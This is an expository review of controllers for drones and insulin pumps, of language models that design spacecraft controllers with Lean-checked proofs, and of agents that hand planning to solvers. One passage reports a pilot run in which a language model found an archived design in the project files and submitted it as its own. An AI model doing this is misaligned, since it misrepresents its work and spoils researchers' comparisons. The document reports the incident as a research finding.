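The planner in *LOONG* (2026), which flies small drones quickly among obstacles, makes a different compromise. It strictly enforces its safe corridor only for the first part of each plan, because keeping the whole plan inside would shorten the plan and slow the drone whenever the corridor suddenly narrowed. The later part of a plan may therefore pass through an obstacle, and the controller has to rely on replanning to correct it in time.

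### Where the gap came from

Model mismatch caused many of the solvers' crashes in the 2023 study, since their success rates fell sharply when the simulated aerodynamics changed. But Krinner and colleagues' tunnel solver completed every real flight with the simple model, so a better model was not the main remedy. The aerodynamic correction saved only 0.03 seconds a lap in real flight, compared with 0.07 to 0.18 seconds in simulation.

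How the problem was formulated mattered more. Replacing the penalty near the gates with a tunnel raised the success rate from 59.3% to 100%, with the same tuning program and equations. This partly supports Song and colleagues, because the solver improved once it no longer had to stay close to a planned route. But the new version still used optimization, so their diagnosis applies to particular formulations and does not rule out solvers in general.

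*Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (Zhao, Guan and Li, 2025) tested the objective more directly by giving a solver the network's reward for approaching the next gate. Conventional solvers follow the slope of the objective, but this objective jumps when the target switches from one gate to the next, so Zhao and colleagues used random sampling. At each step, the program makes 8,192 random variations of its last plan, simulates them all, and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. With the paper's settings, a plan that scores 0.01 worse than another gets 37% of its weight.

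The results suggest that the objective is not the whole explanation, since this solver did not consistently beat contouring control. In three-lap simulations that used the same sampling method for both objectives, the gate objective was faster on one track (17.16 seconds against 17.43) and slower on the other two (7.47 against 7.14, and 11.16 against 10.26). On a real drone, a conventional contouring solver was faster than both sampling-based controllers, at 5.84 seconds compared with 6.56 for the gate objective. Because the simulations gave every controller an accurate model, they measured speed but could not test the robustness that Song and colleagues attribute to the gate objective. The sampling method also lacks much of what makes a solver attractive for safety. It penalizes forbidden states instead of excluding them, and it averages random plans, which does not produce a duality gap.

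Computing time is hard to separate from the objective. The actual goal is to minimize the time of the whole flight, but solving that problem takes hours. The controller has to respond within hundredths of a second, so it follows a timetable or route instead. Krinner and colleagues' solver looks only 0.8 seconds ahead and runs on a computer on the ground. Reinforcement learning does the slow computation before the flight, with rewards that can cover the whole race. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) names short planning horizons and the need for an accurate model as the main weaknesses of model predictive control in racing.

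Zhao and colleagues measured one effect of limited computing power. The sampling solver took 0.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card but 6.7 milliseconds on the drone's computer, and they reduced the number of samples to 2,048 for real flights. With the contouring objective, the drone then took 7.13 seconds to complete a flight that took 5.84 seconds with the conventional solver. They attribute the difference to the smaller number of samples.

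Zhao and colleagues point out that racing networks tend to overfit to the track they trained on, whereas a solver can handle new gate positions immediately. This advantage hardly matters to a racing team if training takes ten minutes, but it would matter for a drone that has to search an unfamiliar building.

### Races against human champions

Krinner and colleagues note that drones following a solver's time-optimal trajectories had outperformed expert pilots. Neural networks later did the same. In June 2022, Song and colleagues raced a network against three professional pilots, including a former Drone Racing League world champion. The network flew the fastest laps, though it had near-perfect position measurements from motion capture and reacted with less delay than the pilots. Another network, Swift, beat champions the same year using an onboard camera and sensors.

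In April 2025, the organizers of a drone race in Abu Dhabi banned all external positioning. Every team flew the same 966-gram drone, with one camera and motion sensors, on a track with 11 gates. A team from Delft University of Technology won, and *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes its system. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, according to *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026).

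The Delft controller is a guidance and control network, like those used to land rockets. It has three hidden layers of 64 units, so each command takes roughly 10,000 multiplications. It runs 500 times a second on the drone's small flight-control chip and drives the motors without the usual controllers in between. The drone reached 28.2 metres per second, or just over 100 km/h.

In the knockout races against three human world champions, the drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while its opponents recorded no time. Neither racer recorded a time in the final, and the drone won the title. Human pilots' times in other heats included 19.14 and 20.74 seconds.

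The team trained several networks, and the faster ones crashed more. The most reliable network took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. The one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and succeeded in five of seven. Bahnam and colleagues trace both of its crashes to the accelerometer, which reached its limit of 16 times gravity and caused errors in the drone's estimate of its position. They fixed this with ordinary equations that model the drone. When the sensor reaches its limit, the program uses the acceleration predicted by the model instead. The next three flights all succeeded.

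A more conventional system at the same event, with separate planning and control, reached only 43.2 km/h in the time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). This is a poor comparison of controllers because the two teams also wrote different software for locating the drone, and a drone that is unsure of its position has to fly slowly whatever its controller. *Race to Recovery* calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach at the limits of a vehicle's handling, ahead of expert humans and the best model predictive control. That is a fair description of the race results, but in the closest controlled comparison, on the Split-S track, the solver and the network performed almost equally well.

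### A network that copies an insulin solver

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control program. A model predictive version plans doses for the next few hours and replans after each glucose reading.

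Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to reproduce the doses of their own model predictive controller, then compared the two. In the trial, described in the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), 15 adults with type 1 diabetes stayed in a hotel and used each system for 20 hours, keeping to their daily routines as far as possible. Everyone used both systems in random order (a randomized crossover), so differences between people largely cancelled out. Participants and staff knew which system was running, according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*.

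The network kept glucose in the target range 86% of the time and the solver 87%, a difference of 12 minutes over 20 hours. The network needed about a sixth as much computation as the solver.

A network trained to imitate a solver should perform about as well as the solver. Suppose the solver would give 0.30 units of insulin in some situation and the network gives 0.34. Training moves the network towards 0.30, even if 0.34 would have been better for the patient. A perfect copy would produce exactly the solver's results, and a slightly inaccurate one usually does nearly as well, because the next glucose reading lets it correct part of its error. A copy can beat a controller only if it imitates something better than that controller, such as a solver that has hours to compute each answer. The landing networks are trained on precomputed optimal trajectories in the hope of gaining this advantage.

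The benefit is therefore reduced computation. Current systems adjust the dose only every five minutes, so meeting a deadline is not difficult, but a pump has a small processor and battery, and the University of Virginia researchers consider the network more suitable for such devices. They also hope that a network could keep learning from its wearer's data. That would go beyond copying, and each change would weaken the evidence from earlier trials.

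### What the copy loses

A solver can enforce a maximum dose or a minimum predicted glucose level as a constraint on every answer. If the problem is convex, it can also supply a duality gap, which bounds how far the answer is from optimal. A network trained to imitate the solver's answers provides neither guarantee, because training reduces the average error without bounding the largest error. A few lines of code can cap the network's dose, but enforcing the minimum on predicted glucose requires running the prediction model, which brings back part of the computation the network was meant to save.

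Engineers also can't list all the copy's mistakes, as they can for a compressed collision-avoidance table. With a reading every five minutes and 400 possible values per reading, an hour of glucose data has about 10³¹ possible combinations, too many to check, and a dosing program also has to account for earlier insulin doses.

The same group later developed a smaller network, used in a system called AIDANET. It needs 11 Kb of storage instead of about 3,500, according to the systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. In a check on past data, 99% of the smaller network's doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, with no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the lower end of the target range.

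That is a close match, but whether it is safe depends on how the errors are distributed. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, an error of 0.0317 units changes glucose by 1.6 mg/dL. If the network overdosed by that amount every five minutes for an hour, the extra insulin would lower glucose by 19 mg/dL in total. The remaining 1% of doses, about three a day at that rate, could have larger errors. The absence of deviations at readings below 70 mg/dL is reassuring, but insulin takes hours to act, so the doses that cause low glucose are given earlier, while the reading is still normal.

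*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports that six adults then used AIDANET at home for a week. Their glucose was in range 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% during a week of their usual care. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% under usual care, or about ten minutes more a day. With six people, either difference could be due to chance. The trial did not include the original solver, so it cannot show whether replacing the solver worsened glucose control.

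AIDANET can also run without being told about meals, while most current systems still need that information, according to the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology. A network can contribute more to handling unannounced meals, since no equation predicts when someone will eat. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) kept a model predictive controller for routine dosing and added a network that detects meals and recommends a dose for them. The network detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 26 minutes. But about one in six of its detections was false, and insulin for a meal that nobody ate can cause dangerously low glucose. In this design, engineers can verify the solver and the limit on each meal dose, but they have to test the detector on people.

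### Rare failures

Time in range is an average, so it can stay high despite a dangerous episode. The 15 participants in the hotel trial spent a total of 18,000 minutes on the network. If one of them had had severely low blood glucose for half an hour, the group's time in range would have fallen by 0.17 percentage points, a drop that could be lost in rounding.

The week at home produced no serious adverse events in 42 person-days. By the same statistics as for the braking network, this shows only, with 95% confidence, that such events happen less than about once every 14 days. To show that they happen less than once in 100 years of use, researchers would need 300 person-years without one, or a week from each of about 15,600 people. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, describes a combined analysis of 65 randomized trials of automated insulin delivery, which had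 only 3,623 participants in total.

Racing has the opposite problem, because crashes are common. Ten flights without a crash are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, so Krinner and colleagues' results cannot show whether their solver is safe enough to fly near people. Researchers can simulate many more flights, but a simulator reproduces only the failures that its designers included. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it did not accurately reproduce errors in the camera-based position estimate.

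Comparing a solver with its copy also cannot reveal failures they share, such as dosing too much insulin when the glucose sensor reads too high.

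## Language models that design controllers with proofs

The drone and insulin networks make every decision during operation, so the safety evidence has to cover the networks themselves. AI can instead be used only before deployment, to help design a controller that contains no AI. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) used language models this way for simulated spacecraft in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*. In two of their three tasks, the finished controller multiplies four measurements by a table of eight numbers to get two thrust commands. This takes eight multiplications and six additions, so the controller's running time is easy to bound.

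The approach takes its name from proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee described in 1996. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the host computer's safety rules, and the host checks the proof before running the program. The host does not have to trust the supplier, because a bad proof fails the check. Their example was a packet filter, a small program that runs inside the core of the operating system and selects network packets for an application. In Jain and colleagues' version, the untrusted supplier is a language model and the proof is about how a spacecraft moves.

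### A Lyapunov function in two lines

Suppose a vehicle is x metres from its target and moving at v metres per second. Once a second, the controller sets the acceleration to −0.75x − 1.75v. In a simple model, the state one second later is:

x⁺ = x + v
v⁺ = −0.75x − 0.75v

The obvious measure of progress, x² + v², can rise. If the vehicle is at the target but moving at 1 metre per second, it goes from 1 to 1.56. A better measure is V = (x + v)² + (0.75x + v)². Substituting the new state makes the first bracket a quarter of x + v and the second bracket zero, so

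V⁺ = (x + v)²/16 ≤ V/16.

V is positive everywhere except at rest on the target, and each step reduces it to at most a sixteenth of its previous value. V is therefore a Lyapunov function, which proves without simulation that the vehicle approaches the target from every starting state.

A Lyapunov function can also bound the arrival time. When the vehicle is at rest one metre away, V is 1.5625, and V is never less than 0.0176 times x² + v². After five steps, √(x² + v²) must therefore be below 0.02. The vehicle actually gets that close in four steps. Another Lyapunov function for the same controller could give a looser bound, so the designer has to choose the controller and the certificate together. For one of Jain and colleagues' pursuit controllers, switching to a textbook certificate worsened the guaranteed capture radius from 0.0286 to 0.0452.

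### The search loop

The search is limited to linear controllers, like the one above, and certificates V that are quadratic in the state, which leaves eight numbers to choose for the controller and ten for the certificate. A run starts with 28 designs and lasts 24 generations. In every third generation, the language model receives the best designs with their scores and proposes eight new ones. Random mutation produces the rest, so only about one proposal in eight comes from the model.

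A checker then tests each design using exact fractions. In the example, the condition V⁺ ≤ V/16 holds because V/16 − V⁺ equals (0.75x + v)²/16, and a square cannot be negative. The checker tries to write each condition as a sum of squares in this way, which takes milliseconds, and rejects the design if it can't. Exact arithmetic matters even for simple quantities. Rounded arithmetic gave one time bound as 10,000 steps when the correct value was 10,001.

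Certified designs rank above all others, and a run can return only a certified design. For the best run of each method, a program also writes a Lean file that contains the squares. Lean then checks the algebra without searching for a proof or using a language model.

### Docking, pursuit and attitude control

In the docking task, a spacecraft starts a little over a metre from its target and must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. The score is the number of one-second steps within which the certificate guarantees arrival, to within 2 centimetres and 2 centimetres per second. In the pursuit task, the target dodges with a thrust of up to 0.01 metres per second squared. The score is a radius, combining distance and relative speed, that the certificate guarantees against every possible dodge, whereas a simulation could test only some of them.

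In attitude control, the spacecraft has to turn to a required orientation. The equations are nonlinear because they involve rotations. The search chooses 15 numbers, and the score is the largest pointing error from which the spacecraft can start at rest and still be inside the certified region. The search uses rounded arithmetic here, but all 158 final designs passed an exact check afterwards.

Jain and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b with several classical methods. One was random mutation alone, and another was CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adapts the size and direction of its steps. For docking they added a conventional design method that alternates between improving the controller and improving the certificate by convex optimization, and for pursuit a systematic grid of controllers. Each method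 had about 20 runs and the same limit on proposals. These are the medians:

| | Docking, steps (lower is better) | Pursuit, radius (lower is better) | Attitude, degrees (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.0286 | 105.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.0296 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.0299 | 102.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.0401 | 99.9 |
| Random mutation | 152 | 0.0414 | 98.7 |
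| CMA-ES | 182 | 0.0445 | 105.2 |
| Conventional method for the task | 52 | 0.0339 | – |
| Classical certificate optimizer | 40 | 0.0286 | – |
| Hand-tuned law | – | – | 126.9 |

Astra and Sol beat the conventional method in every run of docking and pursuit. But the conventional method chooses its certificates by textbook rules, whereas the language models could choose certificates that improved the score. To test how much this difference mattered, Jain and colleagues added a classical optimizer that also chooses its certificate to improve the score, and it closed most of the gap. On docking, they detected no difference between the optimizer and either model. On pursuit, the optimizer beat Sol and came within 0.2% of Astra, and a finer search with textbook convex methods then matched Astra's radius. The optimizer's solver typically ran for three minutes on docking and eight on pursuit.

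On these two tasks, there is little reason to prefer a language model to a good classical optimizer. Astra's result on the pursuit task is also hard to interpret, because Astra proposed the same final design in its first batch in all 20 runs. It may have worked the design out or recalled something similar from its training data, and the experiments do not show which.

Language models might have more to offer on attitude control, where the certificate conditions are harder to optimize directly, though no model detectably beat CMA-ES in the main comparison. Every median was more than 20 degrees below a law the researchers had tuned by hand. The starting designs were deliberately weak, so these results partly measure how much a search can improve a design in 120 proposals. When Opus wrote every proposal instead of about one in five, its median rose to 115.7 degrees, and one run reached 128.2,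 slightly better than the hand-tuned law. The same change lowered Sol's median to 93.7 because Sol kept submitting near-copies of the same design.

### Checking during the search or afterwards

A simpler approach would be to search for a controller that performs well in simulation and look for a certificate at the end. Jain and colleagues tested this on docking by comparing two searches that used random mutation and no language model. Both ranked designs by the same score in simulation, but one reserved half the parent slots in each generation for certified designs, while the other ignored certificates.

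The search produced 515 new certified designs out of 10,120 with the reserved places, including some in every run, and none without them. The unrestricted search started with 144 certified designs and had lost all of them after the first generation. The researchers then tried to compute new certificates for the 9,399 of its controllers that passed a basic stability test, and they succeeded for two.

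The other 9,397 controllers were not necessarily unsafe. Some may have certificates that are not quadratic or that the repair methods missed. The researchers also found no certificate for a standard textbook controller, though it never broke the speed limit in simulation. But an engineer who needs a proof cannot use a controller without a known certificate. The experiment covers only one task and one way of mutating designs, but it suggests that teams who optimize first and verify later may end up with very little they can verify.

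### Designs that fit the wrong model

The simple model above contains the same error as the docking and pursuit certificates. If the vehicle is one metre from the target and approaching at 1 metre per second (x = 1, v = −1), the controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. In the model, the vehicle covers the whole metre in the next second and comes to rest on the target. In reality, it slows down during that second and stops after half a metre. V rises from 0.06 to 0.39 instead of falling to zero. The vehicle still reaches the target eventually, but this proof no longer applies.

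The model, an Euler step, leaves out the effect of thrust on position within each second. Jain and colleagues rechecked 24 designs with zero-order-hold equations, which include this effect. All 24 kept some guarantee, and the docking times changed little, by factors of 0.78 to 1.08. On pursuit, however, the six designs with the smallest radii got much worse, with their radii growing by factors of 2.9 to 4.7, compared with 1.04 to 1.55 for the other six. Under these equations, the design from the conventional grid has a radius of at most 0.053, while the six that previously had the smallest radii all have at least 0.083.

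The classical optimizer's design was among the six, so this weakness is not specific to language models. Any strong search can fit a design closely to the details of its model, including the wrong ones. One of the leading pursuit controllers has almost the same gains as the example here. Those gains work well in the Euler model because they bring the vehicle to rest in few steps.

The pursuit model also puts no limit on the pursuer's thrust. In simulation, Astra's design reached an acceleration of 0.92 metres per second squared, more than four times the limit used to recheck docking designs with realistic thrusters. Under that limit, 11 of 12 docking designs still had a certificate, but those certificates did not include the guarantee about the speed limit. The docking certificates also hold only for measurement errors of up to 2.5 to 4.8% of the docking tolerance, which for position is between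 half a millimetre and a millimetre.

### What a fixed form excludes

A linear controller computes thrust as a weighted sum of distance and speed, so it cannot switch to a different behaviour near an obstacle, plan a detour or keep an engine above its minimum thrust. The search cannot add these abilities, because the language model only supplies numbers and never changes the controller's code. This kind of design can therefore replace a learned policy for a narrow control task whose equations are known, but not one that reads camera images or picks a route. The quadratic certificate can also only describe safe regions shaped like ellipsoids.

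In return, a template can write the proofs automatically, because every design of the same form needs the same kind of proof. Without a template, a person or a model has to find the proof. Jain and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on 11 proof steps that their templates could already handle. They gave it no plan to follow, and it completed none of the steps. They did not try a stronger model.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model choose the formulas as well. In one problem, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a nonlinear control law and the barrier function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. This circle contains every starting point and does not touch the forbidden disc. The proof must also show that the control law respects its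 limits and that the motion on the circle always points inwards. SMT solvers proved three of the four resulting conditions. The fourth, on the direction of motion, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The language model then proved it in Lean on the third attempt.

The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the model had one attempt and no feedback. It beat existing tools by 40 problems to 11 on the 51 that at least one of those tools could handle. The conditions stay fixed while the model revises a proof, so it cannot succeed by proving something easier.

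Cao and colleagues accept any valid certificate and do not try to make the certified region large or the controller fast, so a verified controller may still be a poor one. Users also have to trust the SMT solvers that settled 253 of the 296 conditions in the verified problems, and these are much larger programs than Lean's core.

### AutoOPT: optimization algorithms with proofs

Researchers can design solvers in a similar way. Lean-PEP checks convergence bounds for known algorithms. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) describes AutoOPT, which also searches for the algorithm.

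AutoOPT first uses numerical optimization to search for an algorithm's step sizes and the weights of its convergence proof at the same time, so every permitted solution gives both an algorithm and its proof. Because the problem is not convex, the researchers could confirm the global optimum for their first new method only for runs of one to five steps, and found only local optima for six to 25. A language model then uses these numbers to propose formulas that hold for any number of steps, and turns the weights into a Lyapunov proof. Finally, a coding agent formalizes the theorem and proof for Lean to check.

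The first new method minimizes the slope of a smooth convex function. If R is the distance from the starting point to a minimum and L limits how fast the slope can change, the Lyapunov quantity starts at no more than LR²/(2Ω). It never rises, and it ends at no less than Ω/(2L) times the squared slope. Here Ω is a constant that grows with the number of steps N. Putting the two ends together gives

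squared slope ≤ L²R²/Ω² ≤ 47.3 L²R²/(N + 1)⁴.

The best earlier guarantee had 64 in place of 47.3 and N + 2 in place of N + 1. It had already reached the fourth power, which no method can improve on, so the gain is a factor of about 1.35. For long runs, the same guarantee takes about 7% fewer steps.

The second method is for functions whose curvature has a positive lower limit μ as well as the upper limit L. After n steps, the function's excess over its minimum is at most 4(1 − √(μ/L))²ⁿ times its initial value. If μ is a hundredth of L, 73 steps guarantee a millionfold reduction. Other researchers had found this method numerically, but only for up to five steps at one setting. The two Lean projects contain 7,384 and 7,985 lines.

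Unlike in proof-carrying evolution, a conventional solver finds the good designs here, and the language model supplies the general formula and the proof, which used to take experts a lot of time. Neither method could run a safety-critical controller yet because, as with Lean-PEP, the theorems don't cover hard constraints, rounding or the code itself. AutoOPT also cannot design second-order methods, which include the interior-point solvers that most embedded controllers would need.

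### Who checks that the theorem is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem states the property the designers wanted. For the vehicle in the example, Lean would accept a valid proof that V never rises, even though that property would allow the vehicle to hover a metre from its target forever.

Both projects try to reduce how much a human must review. Jain and colleagues' certificates merge the spacecraft's equations, the time step and the controller into one set of coefficients that is hard to recognise. A companion proof therefore lists each of them separately and shows that together they give those coefficients, so a reviewer can read the short list instead of the coefficients. In AutoOPT, a separate program called a comparator confirms which statements Lean has accepted and which assumptions the proofs used. The researchers then compare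 the formal theorem with the one in their paper before they call it verified. Kim and colleagues warn that a formal statement can be weaker than the sentence it is meant to express.

The software that checks proofs also needs review. Jain and colleagues' checker originally read the list of a proof's assumptions from a log that the proof file could write to, so a file could print a false list. In a test, the checker accepted a proof of a false statement. It now gets the list directly from Lean.

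In a pilot run, a language model with access to the project's files found an archived design and submitted it as its own. The design's certificate was still valid, so the controller would have been as safe as any other certified one. But the copying invalidated the comparison between search methods, so the researchers discarded the run and hid the files. A new run from the same starting point, without access to the files, produced a bound 2.6 times worse.

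None of these checks would have caught the error in the pursuit designs. The companion proofs correctly confirmed that the certificates used the stated Euler model, but someone still had to notice that this model leaves out the spacecraft's movement due to thrust during the second in which the thruster fires.

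## Language-model agents that hand planning to a solver

The language models that helped design spacecraft controllers finished their work before the controllers ran. But an agent that books trips or draws up staff rotas gets a new problem with every request, so nobody can prove its plans correct in advance. One remedy is to have a language model turn the request into variables, constraints and an objective, which a solver uses to find a plan or prove that none exists. The model then reports the result in plain language. The solver's guarantee holds for every request, but it covers only the problem the model wrote down, which may differ from the one the user had in mind.

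### From a message to a schedule

Suppose a laboratory manager sends an agent this message: "Ana, Ben and Chloe need the lab tomorrow, one at a time. It's open from 9 to 2. Ana needs two hours and the others need one each. Ben has to be done by 11. Chloe is measuring Ana's samples, which have to cool for an hour first. Please finish as early as possible."

The model introduces three variables, a, b and c, for the times at which Ana, Ben and Chloe start. It then writes the constraints:

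- The lab is open: a, b and c are at least 9, and a + 2, b + 1 and c + 1 are at most 14.
- Ben finishes by 11: b + 1 ≤ 11.
- The samples cool: c ≥ a + 3.
- Ana and Ben don't overlap: a + 2 ≤ b or b + 1 ≤ a.
- Ben and Chloe don't overlap: b + 1 ≤ c or c + 1 ≤ b.
- Ana and Chloe don't overlap: a + 2 ≤ c or c + 1 ≤ a.

The objective is to end the last session as early as possible. Ana cannot go before Ben, because she would finish at 11 at the earliest and Ben would miss his deadline. So Ben starts at 9, Ana at 10 and Chloe at 1, and the last session ends at 2, the earliest time the constraints allow.

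If the lab closed at 1, no schedule would exist. A solver can prove this and return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. Here the core consists of the opening time, the closing time, Ben's deadline, the cooling time and the rule that Ana and Ben don't overlap. Relaxing any one of them makes a schedule possible, so the agent can ask the manager, for example, whether Ben could stay until noon.

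Suppose the model leaves out the cooling constraint and the lab closes at 2 as before. The solver returns a schedule that ends at 1, perhaps with Ben at 9, Ana at 10 and Chloe at noon. It also proves that no schedule can end sooner, since the work takes four hours. The proof is correct, but the samples are still hot when Chloe arrives. Two other orders also end at 1, and in both, Chloe measures the samples before Ana has made them. Nothing in the output looks wrong, and the schedule seems better than the correct one because it ends an hour earlier. If the lab did close at 1, the same omission would hide that the request is impossible.

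### What each kind of solver can express and prove

| | How the problem is written | What the solver can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | Actions, each with conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it | A sequence of actions that reaches the goal, or that none exists; some planners also prove that no sequence is shorter |
| SMT solver | Logical and arithmetic constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Values that satisfy every constraint, or an unsatisfiable core |
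| Mixed-integer optimizer | Linear constraints and a linear objective, with some variables restricted to whole numbers | A plan and a bound on how far it is from the best one |

Classical planners suit problems where nobody knows in advance how many actions the plan needs. They usually take input in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), with one file for the available actions and another for the objects, starting situation and goal. In the lab, the action "start Chloe's session" would require the room to be free and the samples to be cool. Basic PDDL has no clock times, so it could express the order of the sessions but not Ben's deadline.

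An SMT solver accepts the "or" in the overlap rule directly. A mixed-integer optimizer needs an extra variable y that is 0 or 1, and two linear constraints: a + 2 ≤ b + 10(1 − y) and b + 1 ≤ a + 10y. If y is 1, the first constraint puts Ana before Ben and the second has no effect. If y is 0, the second puts Ben before Ana and the first has no effect. This reformulation is easy to get wrong, but it lets the optimizer use branch and bound. All three kinds of solver can run out of time on large problems, in which case they return no proof.

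### Solvers against the models of 2023 and 2024

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to a classical planner. A human expert wrote the file defining the actions for each type of task, and GPT-4 wrote only the file describing the starting situation and the goal. The tests covered seven types of robot task, such as stacking blocks and mixing cocktails, with 20 tasks of each type. GPT-4 gave a correct plan for 24 of the 140 tasks by itself and 97 with the planner.

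Without a worked example of a correct file in GPT-4's prompt, the combined system solved nothing. In one such attempt at block stacking, GPT-4's file used a made-up condition that the planner did not support and omitted the fact that one of the blocks was on the table. Most of the remaining failures also came from faulty files. In 20 floor-painting tasks, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the planner's robots could not move and the system solved none of them. These errors were at least visible, because the planner found no plan.

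Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan by themselves. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. They also argued that a model cannot do principled reasoning because it spends the same time on each word of its answer, however hard the problem is. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them, so asking it to criticize its own work did not help.

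They also objected to using models only as translators, because the user can then ask only for what the solver's language can express. In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a complete plan, and separate programs called critics check it. Each critic checks one requirement and reports any errors, which the model uses to try again. For the lab, one critic would reject a noon start for Chloe because the samples were still cooling. An accepted plan meets every requirement the critics check, but the loop may fail to find a plan that exists, and it cannot prove that no plan exists. With up to 15 rounds of criticism, GPT-4's success rate reached 82% on block stacking and 70% on a delivery task. The rate was only about 10% when the researchers disguised the block problems by renaming the objects and actions.

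Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, tested the translation approach on TravelPlanner, a set of requests for trips within the United States. Each request combines dates, a budget and preferences about hotels and food. The model wrote a list of steps and turned it into code for an SMT solver, guided by three examples that people had worked out. These are the shares of requests for which each method produced a fully valid trip, on the benchmark's 180 validation requests unless the table notes otherwise:

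| Method | Valid trips |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, gathering information and planning by itself | 0.6% |
| GPT-4, with all the information supplied | 4.4% |
| o1-preview, with all the information supplied | 10.0% |
| LLM-Modulo with GPT-4 Turbo, as cited by Hao and colleagues | 20% |
| LLM-Modulo with o1-preview, as cited by Hao and colleagues | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus with the SMT solver | 93.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus with the SMT solver, on 1,000 test requests | 93.9% |

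On the test requests, the system with Claude 3 Opus delivered 954 trips, of which 15 were invalid. An SMT solver doesn't return values that break its constraints, so these errors presumably came from the code around it. Solving took an average of 38 seconds, and 1.3% of requests exceeded the 30-minute limit.

The unsatisfiable core helped the system revise impossible requests. In one example, the solver traced a trip's failure to its first flight, and the model then found no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford and suggested another destination. On 39 impossible requests for international trips, the system found an acceptable change 81.6% of the time, averaged over simulated users with different preferences. Without the solver, the rate was 25.2%.

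### Newer models without a solver

Recent evidence has weakened the claim that language models can't plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks of eight types from an international planning competition and checked every plan with a separate program. The tasks were far harder than those in earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks to stack. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

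| | Ordinary names | Names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Replacing the names tests whether a model relies on familiar words, and doesn't affect a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after the change. Its reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight task types from their structure alone, but it also did nearly as well as before on the four it didn't recognize.

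The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in a domain with repetitive action patterns, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On tasks with planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models also used far more computing power and energy, and they cannot guarantee a shortest plan. Newer models have replaced all the language models in the table, so these figures probably understate what language models can do now.

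More importantly for agents, the models received each task already translated into PDDL. The results show that models can search for a plan, but not that they can work out the problem from a user's message.

*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) tested models on problems described in ordinary language and found worse results. All the models fell to 20% or less when they had to plan the stacking of 30 blocks themselves. Some were open models small enough to run on a single graphics card, which may explain part of the contrast with Gemini. The models did better at translating the problems into PDDL. When a weaker model received one sentence at a time and wrote one line of PDDL for each, its share of correct files for 100 blocks rose from 30% to 100%. However, the classical planner ran out of time on the larger problems, so the researchers had to check those files against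 reference files, and a user would still have been left without a plan.

For travel, the gap between solvers and other methods has also narrowed. *TriFlow* (2025) describes a group of GPT-4o agents that retrieve information, draft a trip and revise it up to eight times. The agents produced valid trips for 91.1% of TravelPlanner's validation requests, close to the SMT system's 93.3%. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) describes a broader test that uses real users' questions and includes impossible requests and requests with missing details. GPT-5.1 scored about 74 out of 100 at the time, and the researchers considered the task "far from solved".

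### How often the translation is wrong

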